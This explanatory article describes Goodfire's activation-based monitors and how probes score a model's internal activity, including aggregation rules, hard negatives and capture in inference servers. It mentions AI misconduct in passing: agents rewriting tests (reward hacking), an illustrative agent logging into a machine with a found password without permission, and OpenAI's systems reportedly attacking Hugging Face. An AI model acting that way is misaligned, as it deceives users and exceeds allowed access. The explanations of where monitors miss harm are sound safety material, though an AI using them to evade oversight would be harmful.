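# Goodfire's monitors for detecting harmful behavior from a model's internal activity

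## What Goodfire released in October 2026

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. On 8 October 2026 it released a set of monitors that read a language model's internal activity while the model is working. They flag activity that looks like harmful behavior, such as an attempt to break into a computer. Goodfire calls them "inside-out" monitors. The usual way to monitor an AI system is to have a second model read its input and output text. Goodfire's monitors instead read the numbers the model computes while producing its output.

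Goodfire released the monitors to customers through Baseten, which Contrary Research describes as a provider of infrastructure for running proprietary and open-source models. In Goodfire's test on Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the monitors flagged 93% of harmful sessions and 5.5% of harmless ones. TechCrunch reported the release the same day. According to news coverage, the monitors are based on a Goodfire study from September 2026. Little else about the product is public, and most of what outsiders can learn about how such a system works comes from several laboratories' publications on similar monitors.

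### What customers can watch for

Customers can use the monitors to watch for offensive hacking, misuse of a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and reward hacking.

Offensive hacking means breaking into computer systems, and much of it looks the same as defensive work. A security team scanning its own network for weak points types the same commands as an intruder scanning someone else's, so a monitor that reacted only to the commands would flag many honest professionals. The attacker can also be an AI model. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's own autonomous systems. A hacking monitor therefore has to catch both users who direct a model at a target and models that attack something while doing an ordinary job.

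With chemical and biological weapons, the concern is almost entirely about the user, who wants information or a plan. The timing of a flag matters more than it does for an intrusion, because dangerous instructions may cause harm as soon as the user has read them. An intrusion usually takes many steps, so a flag partway through can still prevent the later ones.

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by cheating instead of doing what was intended. For example, a programmer asks a model to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the model rewrites the tests instead. This harms the user, though the harm may be no worse than a broken feature that everyone believes is working. Reward hacking is also probably the hardest of these behaviors to define for a machine. A weapons monitor can rely partly on recognizing the subject matter, but reward hacking can occur in any subject.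 Editing a test file is cheating if the test was right and good practice if the test was wrong. A monitor that detects one of these behaviors well may therefore not detect another as well.

### The basic concepts, with an example

An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and open files. It keeps acting over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. Suppose a developer asks an agent why a company's test server is slow. The agent's software sends the instruction to the model, which responds with a command to list the running programs. That request and response make up one exchange. The software runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and starts the next exchange by sending everything back to the model. After forty exchanges, the agent reports that a backup job was overloading the disk. The whole run, from the instruction to the report, is one session,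 even though the developer typed only one sentence.

Suppose the agent finds a password for another machine in a file during the twelfth exchange, then uses it to log in to that machine in the thirteenth, without anyone's permission. Administrators use the same login command routinely, and it is wrong here only because of the rest of the session.

An external monitor is a separate language model that reads the text a model receives or produces. Here it would read the instruction, the contents of the file and the login command, and judge whether something was wrong. An internal monitor reads the model's activations.

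A language model handles text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. The login command might be a dozen tokens. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The numbers the model computes for each token along the way are called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that Goodfire used in an earlier product, the main list of activations has 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, or about 655,000 per token across all 80 layers. A person reading the transcript sees only the login command, but the activations may also carry traces of how the model represents the situation, such as that the password belongs to somebody else. Internal monitoring depends on the activations often carrying such traces, and only experiments can show whether they do and how reliably.

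Nobody can read 655,000 numbers by eye, so this is done with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one kind of content or behavior. Training a probe requires examples that somebody has already labeled harmful or harmless. Labeling takes effort, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to do without it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked out individual neurons, the small computing units inside a layer, in open-weight models by looking at what made each one fire and what it contributed to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This suggests that labeling is worth the effort. The comparison doesn't show much about agents, though, because harmful text is easier to identify than an unauthorized login halfway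 through a repair job.

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises a flag. Two rates measure how well the resulting monitor works. The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. For example, if a monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful sessions and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 3%. Lowering the threshold will catch more of the 20 harmful sessions it missed, but will also flag more harmless ones. A detection rate is not very informative without the false-positive rate, because a monitor could detect 100% of harmful sessions by flagging every session.

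It also matters whether a rate is measured per exchange or per session. For example, if a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, and one flagged exchange were enough to flag the session, a harmless session of forty exchanges would have a 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, chance of not being flagged, assuming the errors were independent. The monitor would then flag about a third of harmless sessions of that length. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a low error rate per exchange can still lead to too many false flags in long sessions.

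An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, is one whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download and run. A company that runs one can access all of its activations and attach a probe anywhere in the model. Customers of a closed model can't do this, because they only send text to the developer's servers and get text back, while the activations stay there.

### From Ember to the monitors

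Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists them as chief executive, chief technology officer and chief scientist. McGrath came from Google DeepMind, where he had co-founded the interpretability team, according to Longterm Wiki. Longterm Wiki also reports that Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round in August 2024 and a further $50 million, at a valuation of $200 million, in April 2025. Goodfire's announcement of the second round quoted Ho as wanting to make neural networks "easy to understand, design, and fix from the inside out", and the name of the monitors seems to echo the phrase. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

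Ember, an early Goodfire product, was a hosted interface that let outside developers inspect and adjust the internals of two Llama models. Developers worked with features, which are patterns of neuron activity that each correspond to a concept a person can name. Goodfire extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations using a long list of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. In hindsight, two of the demonstrations released with Ember look like early versions of the monitors.

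One demonstration was a classifier that judged the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Goodfire built it as a decision tree on three features, which it had labeled "partial ownership stakes," "gradual improvement" and "business expansion." The company suggested that classifiers of this type might be faster and cheaper than prompting a language model. The other demonstration dealt with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The software looked for the internal pattern of a jailbreak and, when it found one, turned up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire said this drastically improved robustness without any loss of speed. Ember thus already combined detection with an automatic response, though on a small scale. Neither demonstration comes close to catching an intruder in the middle of a long session, and a monitor with 75% accuracy would be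 useless for sorting thousands of sessions a day.

Goodfire's later research tool, Silico, is an agent. A team gives it a research goal, and Silico plans experiments, runs them across a cluster of computers and returns results that the team can inspect. Probes and sparse autoencoders are among its tools. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Balsam, puts the price at $1,000 a month. Such a tool is for people who build or study models, a much smaller group than those who only run them.

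Goodfire has also used probes to train models. AI Engineer describes a method called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards, which trains a model to increase a reward based on probes of its internal representations. Goodfire reported in its February announcement that it had halved one language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in reinforcement learning.

The same announcement named "inference-time monitors" as a use of the company's platform, inference being the running of a finished model. The release came eight months later. One obstacle was the size of the models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published later that February, is about collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the larger of Ember's two Llamas. It describes deployed models as reasoning over many steps, calling tools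 and, above all, being big. In May 2026 Goodfire announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, which corporate buyers often ask for and which requires an outside audit of security controls.

Goodfire was also working on preventing unwanted behavior before a model goes into use. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data, described how Goodfire had used its materials to predict how a round of training would change a model's behavior. Goodfire traced unwanted behavior back to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire had repeated its work on debugging training data at the scale of Kimi K3. If this kind of debugging worked perfectly, developers would not need to monitor models for reward hacking, but they would still need to monitor for deliberate misuse by users, which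 training data does not cause.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organizations that would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Some researchers question how much the assessors will be able to see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that their access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

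OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published the same month. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders reportedly spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information also describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Goodfire is therefore helping to assess a company that considered buying it and that competes with one of its investors, while also selling its own monitors. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

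## How a probe turns internal activity into a score

Probes began as a tool for studying neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a small classifier to each layer of a network, without changing the network itself, to measure how well that layer's numbers separated the inputs into the right categories. A safety monitor uses the same technique with two categories, harmful and harmless.

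Goodfire has not published how it builds the monitors it sells, but a team at Google DeepMind has published its own method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes each step, from the training data to the final decision, for monitors meant to detect when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model for help with cyberattacks. Most of the steps would be similar for any probe.

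### Training

Training starts with labeled text. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples, of which 1,928 were short attack requests that security experts had selected and labeled. Another 1,206 were harmless prompts, some of them from ordinary coding and chat traffic. The other 41 were conversations that start innocently and turn into an attack over several turns. This is very little data by the standards of language models, but it can be enough because the language model has already done the hard part of turning text into numbers that reflect its meaning.

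The next step is to run every example through the model and save the activations. Kramár and colleagues saved them at a single layer, halfway through the model, which keeps the files manageable. In Llama 3.3 70B, the activations for one token at one layer take up about 16 kilobytes (at two bytes per number), so a million tokens take about 16 gigabytes. Saving all 80 layers would take about 1.3 terabytes. Anthropic's probes use every layer, and according to Kramár and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers recommend recomputing the activations during training instead of storing them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, Anthropic's probes also assess a whole exchange, while Google DeepMind's assess only what the user sends.

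A token's activations depend on the tokens before it as well as on the token itself, because the model's layers carry information forward through the text. The activations can therefore differ between an agent's unauthorized login and an administrator's login, even when both use the same command.

The third step is to train the classifier. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which gives token number $j$ the score

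$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k x_{j,k} + b$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of $d$ activations for that token at the chosen layer, and $x_{j,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the list. In Llama 3.3 70B, $d$ is 8,192. The list $w$ contains one weight $w_k$ for each activation, and $b$ is a constant that shifts every score by the same amount. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds everything up. A higher activation counts as evidence of harm if its weight is positive and as evidence against harm if its weight is negative.

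The score can be any number, and a standard function converts it to a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_j = \sigma(s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_j}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of −2 to about 12%, and a score of +6 to about 99.8%. These probabilities are the probe's estimates and may be very inaccurate for text unlike its training data.

Training means finding values of $w$ and $b$ that make the probabilities match the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For an example with label $y$ (1 for harmful and 0 for harmless) and predicted probability $p$, it is

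$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

If a harmful example gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gets 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes add far more to the loss than mild ones. The training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the examples. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 such adjustments, each computed on the whole training set.

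Training a linear probe can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one, as Alain and Bengio noted, so the random starting weights should matter little. More complicated probes can get stuck, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the version that did best on validation data, which is held back from training for such choices. This helped a little, but the choice of design mattered much more.

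The last step is to choose the threshold, also on validation data. The Gemini team's validation data consisted of attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. With those two groups, their rule amounts to choosing the threshold $\tau$ that minimizes

$$E(\tau) = \frac{5\,m(\tau) + 50\,f(\tau)}{55}$$

where $m(\tau)$ is the share of attacks missed at that threshold and $f(\tau)$ is the share of ordinary prompts flagged. One extra percentage point of false flags thus counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the detection rate from 80% to 90% but also raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.2%. The first change lowers the top of the fraction by 0.5 and the second raises it by 0.55, so the rule keeps the higher threshold.

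The weights reflect a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after finding that the probes missed far too many. Someone guarding against biological weapons might give missed attacks a much higher weight, since one missed session could matter more than thousands of false flags. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the probe, so two customers could in principle run the same probe at different thresholds.

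### From token scores to a session score

A linear probe produces one score per token, and a long agent session may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Some rule has to combine these scores into one, and the choice of rule can decide whether the monitor works at all. The most obvious rule is to take the mean:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. Averaging is meant to cancel out random errors on single tokens, and it works well when the whole text is either harmful or harmless. It fails when the harm is brief. Suppose a session has 10,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive ones, perhaps a single command, score +6 and the rest score −2. The mean is (10 × 6 − 9,990 × 2) / 10,000, or about −1.99. Without the harmful command it would have been −2, and no usable threshold can separate the two. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe with this rule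 missed 99% of attacks placed in very long inputs.

Hoagy Cunningham, Alwin Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a remedy in 2025, the exponential moving average. It keeps a running score that gives more weight to recent tokens, and the session's score is the highest value the running score ever reaches:

$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad S_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j$$

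The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of old tokens fades. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used, each new token halves the influence of everything before it. In the example, the running score stays at −2 until the harmful command, then climbs to +5.99 by the command's tenth token, when the thousands of earlier harmless tokens have almost no effect. The drawback is that the score depends mostly on the last few tokens. A single stray token with a score of +6 would lift the running score from −2 to +2, a probability of 88%.

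Both rules treat tokens according to their position. An attention probe instead learns which tokens deserve weight:

$$S_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

In this formula, $y_j$ is a shorter list of numbers that a small neural network computes from the activations $x_j$. The Gemini team's version of that network has two layers with 100 units each. The probe has $H$ parts called heads, and each head $h$ has two learned lists of weights, $v_h$ and $q_h$. The head uses $v_h$ to score each token, much as a linear probe uses $w$, and $q_h$ to determine how much that score counts. Each head outputs a weighted average of its token scores, and the probe adds up these outputs. A head could learn to give almost no weight to boilerplate code and a lot to shell commands.

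However, harmful tokens can still have little effect on the score of a long text. Suppose a probe with one head has learned to give each harmful token nine times the weight of a harmless one. In a text of 100 tokens, ten of them harmful, the harmful ones get half the total weight, and the score is +2. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same ten get less than 1% of the weight, and the score is −1.93. To give the longer text a score of +2, the probe would have to give each harmful token 999 times the weight of a harmless one, and training on short texts never requires such a large difference.

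Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes flag too much in long inputs, but in their measurements the probe missed 88% of attacks in long inputs and raised no false flags. Training on long texts fixed the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the training chips' memory.

They designed MultiMax to work on long texts after training only on short ones. It drops the averaging, and each head simply takes its highest-scoring token:

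$$S_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Taking the maximum over tokens prevents harmless text from diluting the score. The idea seems natural, because an automated search also arrived at it. The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its measured performance, to try about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. Both designs the team picked for further testing took maximums over tokens.

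MultiMax is sensitive to single tokens, since one stray high score is enough to set a head's output. The maximum of rolling means, which Alex McKenzie and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires the high scores to last. It averages every run of $w$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

$$S_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

Here $w$ is the length of the window (a single number, unlike the list of weights in the linear probe), and $t$ is the position of its last token. With $w = 10$, one window in the example covers exactly the ten harmful tokens, so the session's score is +6. A single stray token at +6 would be averaged with nine tokens at −2, giving a window score of only −1.2.

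Kramár and colleagues combined this rule with attention. Inside each window of ten tokens they replaced the plain average with a weighted one,

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{q \cdot y_j}$$

and then took the maximum over all windows. The weights now have to pick out the important tokens among ten, however long the session is. The team chose this design for most of its further experiments.

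The table shows each rule's result for the session with ten harmful tokens and for a harmless session of the same length in which one token scores +6 by accident. The attention probe uses the ninefold weights, and MultiMax has a single head.

| Rule | Ten consecutive tokens at +6 | One stray token at +6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Exponential moving average (α = 0.5) | +5.99 | +2.00 |
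| Attention probe | −1.93 | −1.99 |
| MultiMax | +6.00 | +6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means (ten tokens) | +6.00 | −1.20 |

The rolling mean looks best here partly because the harm fills exactly one window. If the harm produced only three high-scoring tokens in a row, the best window would average +0.4, and a probe with a threshold of +1 would miss it. A 100-token window would have a similar problem with the original ten high-scoring tokens. The right window length depends on how long signs of harm usually last, which may differ between a request for a nerve agent and an AI agent's quiet edit to a test file.

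Every rule that takes a maximum also produces more false flags as sessions get longer. Suppose a harmless session has 10,000 windows, and each has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by accident. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

so the monitor would flag almost one in ten harmless sessions. With a million windows, a false flag would be practically certain. Because neighboring windows overlap, the true rate would be lower, but it would still grow with length. To keep the rate at 1% for sessions of 10,000 windows, the chance per window would have to be about one in a million.

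A threshold chosen on short prompts can be far too low for long sessions. In the Gemini tests, one version of MultiMax with a threshold set on short prompts flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens each. A company that monitors agents would do better to set its threshold on sessions about as long as the ones it expects, even if it trains the probe on short texts.

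Changing the training loss can also help. The labels usually apply to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open with a polite greeting. If the loss required a high score at every token, the probe would have to learn that the greeting is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of Anthropic probes whose training loss addresses this problem. The loss averages the scores over a sliding window and gives the most weight to the positions where the average is highest. For a harmful exchange, a high score in one place is then nearly enough to make the loss small. For a harmless exchange, the loss depends mostly on the position that came closest to a false flag, so training lowers the score there, which directly addresses the weakness of maximums.

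When the model is in use, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number between tokens instead of a list of recent scores. This differs slightly from the rule the probe was trained with. They didn't try the moving average in training, because the sliding window already worked well.

### Topic and intent

Cross-entropy loss depends only on how well the scores match the labels, so a probe can do well in training for the wrong reason. Suppose all the harmful examples are requests to break into computers, and the harmless ones are recipes and office emails. A probe that detects computer security in general will separate them perfectly, but it will also flag harmless requests from a security team scanning its own network.

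A toy example with just two numbers in the activations shows why training doesn't correct this. The first number is 1 if the text is about security and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the writer intends an attack and 0 otherwise. One probe has weights of 8 and 0, another has weights of 0 and 8, and both have a constant of −4. Both give an attack a score of +4 and a recipe −4, so their loss is identical and training doesn't favor either probe. A security audit has the values 1 and 0, so the first probe gives it +4, the same score as an attack, and the second gives it −4.

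If the training data also includes audits labeled harmless, the first probe's loss on each audit is about 4.02 and the second's is about 0.02, so training moves strongly toward the second. Harmless examples that resemble the harmful class, like these audits, are called hard negatives. They matter even more in real models than in the toy version, because the topic of a text tends to show in almost every token, while intent may show in only a few. Without hard negatives, a probe can usually learn the topic more easily than the intent.

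Kramár and colleagues had security experts assemble short hard negatives. These include a request to explain how attackers exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software in the 2017 Equifax breach, requests to review code for weaknesses, and questions from students on security training sites. The team also generated long conversations about security that seem to be building toward an attack but never reach one. Without these, a probe might learn to treat any lengthening conversation about security as suspicious. It's unclear how many hard negatives they trained on, because they mark both kinds as part of the training data but don't include any in their breakdown of the 3,175 training examples.

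They also considered it acceptable to flag hard negatives occasionally. When they computed a probe's overall error, they gave a false flag on a hard negative a weight of 2, against 50 for one on ordinary traffic. That makes sense for a general chatbot, where few users work in security. But hard negatives would be ordinary traffic for a company that sells tools to security professionals, so it would need to give them a higher weight.

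The same problem comes up with other behaviors. A biology monitor needs examples of legitimate vaccine research, and a monitor for reward hacking needs sessions in which an agent changed a test because the test was wrong. The reward hacking examples take a lot of work to collect, since somebody has to check whether each test was right before labeling the session. Hard negatives also cover only the confusions the builders thought of, so a probe trained with security audits may still flag a novelist's questions about a fictional break-in.

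Probes can pick up on other accidental differences, such as writing style. If a language model wrote all the harmful examples and people wrote all the harmless ones, a probe could tell them apart by recognizing machine-written text. Goodfire faced a version of this risk when it built a private-data detector for the Japanese company Rakuten. According to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire employees, Goodfire could not train on real customers' data, so the detector had to learn from synthetic examples and then work on real text in English and Japanese.

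No training data can enable a probe to distinguish an intruder from an auditor if their sessions are identical word for word, because the model computes the same activations for both and the probe gives them the same score. A probe can only use evidence of intent that is in the text and that the model has represented. Other evidence, such as who the customer is and whether they have permission to test the network, has to come from elsewhere.

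### Probes compared with sparse autoencoder features

Goodfire became known for sparse autoencoders, which were the basis of its Ember product, and it could have built its monitors on them. A sparse autoencoder learns its list of patterns without any labels. In the usual design, it computes the strength of pattern number $k$ as

$$a_k = \max(0,\; e_k \cdot x + c_k)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $e_k$ is a learned list of weights and $c_k$ is a constant. Apart from setting negative values to zero, this is the same calculation as a linear probe. The difference is in how the weights come about. Training a probe chooses weights that separate harmful text from harmless text. Training a sparse autoencoder chooses weights that let the whole list of patterns reproduce the model's activations, whatever the text is about. If one of the resulting patterns happens to match "intends to break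 into a computer," it can serve as a detector almost for free. Often the nearest match will be something broader, such as "computer security," or the concept will be spread over dozens of patterns.

Researchers can also train a probe on the pattern strengths instead of the raw activations. The probe can then combine several patterns, and a person can look up which ones contributed to a flag, which is much harder with 8,192 unnamed weights. However, the probe loses any information the autoencoder failed to capture, and a weak trace of bad intent may be the kind of information that gets lost.

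Goodfire's experience seems to partly support this. The notes to the Latent Space interview say that sparse autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting harmful intent, hallucinations and private data. This is notable because Goodfire had sold a product based on such features. But the notes only summarize practitioners' experience and give no figures, and the features may do as well or better on other tasks.

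Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, offered a possible explanation in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He argued that a simple linear classifier can still read concepts from a model's activations, but that sparse autoencoders are built on the wrong assumption that each concept lies along a single line. Models seem to represent the days of the week as a circle, for example, which takes at least two dimensions. An autoencoder has to split the circle into separate patterns, so a person looking for the concept may find only part of it. If harmful intent has a similarly complex shape, a probe trained on labels can use whichever parts help with the task. Goodfire has since developed a variant, the block-sparse featurizer, that describes each concept with a short list of numbers instead of one. Goodfire's published results with this method are mostly about images.

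Probes trained on raw activations are therefore probably the better choice when good labels exist and accuracy matters most. Features are more useful for exploring a model before anyone knows what to look for, or for checking what a probe has learned. If the features most similar to a hacking probe are about security in general, this suggests its builders need more hard negatives.

### What Goodfire has disclosed about its design

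Goodfire has said that the monitors it sells read activations, but not which layers they read, what type of classifier they use, what examples they were trained on, whether those examples include hard negatives, or how the threshold is set. Its figures for the Kimi K3 test are for whole sessions, so the product must have some rule for turning activations into a decision about a session, but Goodfire hasn't disclosed it.

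Judging from Goodfire's earlier work, a reasonable guess is that the product uses small probes on the activations of Kimi K3, the model in the published test. The Latent Space notes describe lightweight probes and safety filters that score individual tokens while a model is running. According to The Cognitive Revolution, participants in a one-day hackathon at Goodfire trained safeguards against hacking on Kimi K3, and a day is plausibly enough to train a small classifier once the infrastructure and labeled examples exist. It is harder to guess whether the probes use raw activations or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Goodfire's write-up of the Rakuten project has "SAE Probes" in its title, so the company has put at least one feature-based detector into commercial use.

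## How activations are read while a model is serving users

Any probe Goodfire uses has to read activations from a model that is serving users. Hosting companies run large models on an inference server, a program that collects requests from many users and spreads the work over the chips. SGLang and vLLM are two leading open-source inference servers. They are fast partly because they merge, split and reorder requests, which makes it harder to tell which activations belong to which user.

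### Prefill and decode

A server handles each request in two phases. The first, prefill, computes the activations for all of the prompt's tokens in parallel, because those tokens are already known. The second, decode, generates the response one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Prefill keeps the chips busy with arithmetic, while decode is much slower per token and spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory.

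In the earlier example of an agent investigating a slow server, the model processes the developer's instruction and the output of each command during prefill. It generates its reasoning and commands, including the unauthorized login, during decode.

In a long conversation, the prompt for the fortieth exchange contains the previous 39. To avoid processing them again, the server keeps its intermediate results in a cache and runs prefill only on the new text. According to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, the share of text the server can reuse this way affects the throughput of each copy of the model more than any other factor.

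The model doesn't recompute activations for cached text, so a probe can't score that text again. The monitor has to keep either the old activations or a summary of them. vLLM can store activations in the same memory system as its cache, but in Kimi K3, one layer's activations take about 14 kilobytes per token (at two bytes per number), roughly half the size of the model's entire attention cache for that token. A summary can be a few numbers for the whole session.

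Large models also have to be split across chips. Kimi K3's parameters take more than 1.4 terabytes, and Baseten uses eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each copy. One way to split a model is tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every layer's parameters and computes part of the layer's result. The chips then exchange and add their parts. A single chip may therefore hold only part of the activations in the middle of a layer.

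### Copying activations out of the server

In February 2026, Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, to train a sparse autoencoder. Eight chips shared the computation within each layer. Goodfire modified SGLang to copy the activations at the end of a layer, just after the chips had merged their results, so it didn't have to assemble them from eight pieces.

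Goodfire next had to move the activations off the chips without making the model wait. Its software first copied them to a reserved area of the chip's own memory, which is fast, and the model kept running. A separate process then moved them to the main computer's memory, and another compressed them and wrote them to disk. The last process also had to work out where each activation came from, because SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and splits long prompts into chunks. A monitor must also track this, or it could flag one customer for another's request.

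This system processed 14,000 tokens per second on an eight-chip machine. Ten such machines could do the whole job in about six hours, whereas Goodfire estimated that a more naive approach would have taken the same machines close to a week. The compressed activations from a single layer took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

Goodfire would have had to adapt the method for Kimi K3. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the total after a given layer is the natural choice to copy. Kimi K3 replaces this total with what Moonshot calls Attention Residuals. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that each part of a layer receives a weighted mixture of the results of earlier blocks of layers, with weights that depend on the token. A probe could read the mixture or one of the stored results, and one may be more informative than the other. Goodfire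 has not said which it reads.

### Monitoring during decode

Goodfire's February project needed only prefill because it could feed the model existing text. A monitor limited to prefill would be little use for monitoring agents. It would read the unauthorized login command only when the agent's software sent it back to the model in the next exchange, after the command had run. If the server had cached the text, the monitor might not read it at all.

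Monitoring decode requires capturing activations without disrupting the server's optimizations. One of these is the CUDA graph, a prerecorded sequence of chip operations that the server replays for each token instead of issuing them one by one. Goodfire left out support for CUDA graphs in February because they mainly help with decode. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a server can capture activations while using CUDA graphs. They made copying the activations one more operation in the graph, so the server can replay it with the others.

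Speculative decoding also complicates monitoring. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that on ordinary chat, the large model typically rejects five of the eight tokens it checks. The large model computes activations for the rejected tokens too, so a monitor that counted them could flag a session for a command that the draft model predicted but the large model rejected. The monitor therefore has to wait until the server has determined which tokens to keep.

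Prefill and decode also often run on different machines, so a monitor's summary of the prompt has to move to the decode machine along with the server's own data. This adds almost nothing to the transfer, since a Kimi K3 server already keeps about 54 megabytes per request for one type of layer alone.

### Updating a score token by token

The summary works only if the monitor can update its score without going back over the whole session. This is easy for a linear probe with a moving average or for MultiMax, which needs only the highest score so far for each head. An attention probe looks harder, because each token's share of the weight depends on all the other tokens. However, its score is a ratio of two sums, and the monitor can update each sum separately. For one head, with the same symbols as before,

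$$N_j = N_{j-1} + e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j), \qquad D_j = D_{j-1} + e^{q \cdot y_j}$$

Both sums start at zero, and the head's score after token $j$ is $N_j / D_j$. This gives exactly the same result as recomputing the score from the first token, because later tokens do not change the activations of earlier ones.

In the earlier example, the attention probe gave each harmless token a weight of 1 and a score of −2. After 9,990 of them, $D$ is 9,990 and $N$ is −19,980. Each of the ten harmful tokens has a weight of 9 and a score of +6, so they add 90 to $D$ and 540 to $N$. The new score is −19,440 / 10,080, or about −1.93, the same as in the earlier example. The monitor needed only the two sums and the ten new tokens to compute it.

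$e^{q \cdot y_j}$ can become too large for the chip to store. The usual solution is to track the largest exponent so far, $M$, and store both sums divided by $e^M$. When a larger exponent appears, the monitor rescales both sums by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Each head then stores three numbers, however long the session is.

Sums from different parts of a text can also be added together, so a server can process a long prompt in chunks or on several chips and combine the results exactly. LMSYS uses the same mathematics to split Kimi K3's own attention across chips.

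The monitor must also continue from the right summary. A server receives each request separately, and nothing in the text marks two requests as part of the same session. The monitor could store its summary alongside the cached text, or the customer could attach a session number to each request. A session number is more reliable, because agent software often replaces a long history with a shorter version. The new prompt then no longer matches the cached text, and without a session number the monitor would lose whatever it had recorded about the earlier part. In one of its tests of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Goodfire replaced the history this way once the conversation reached 300,000 tokens.

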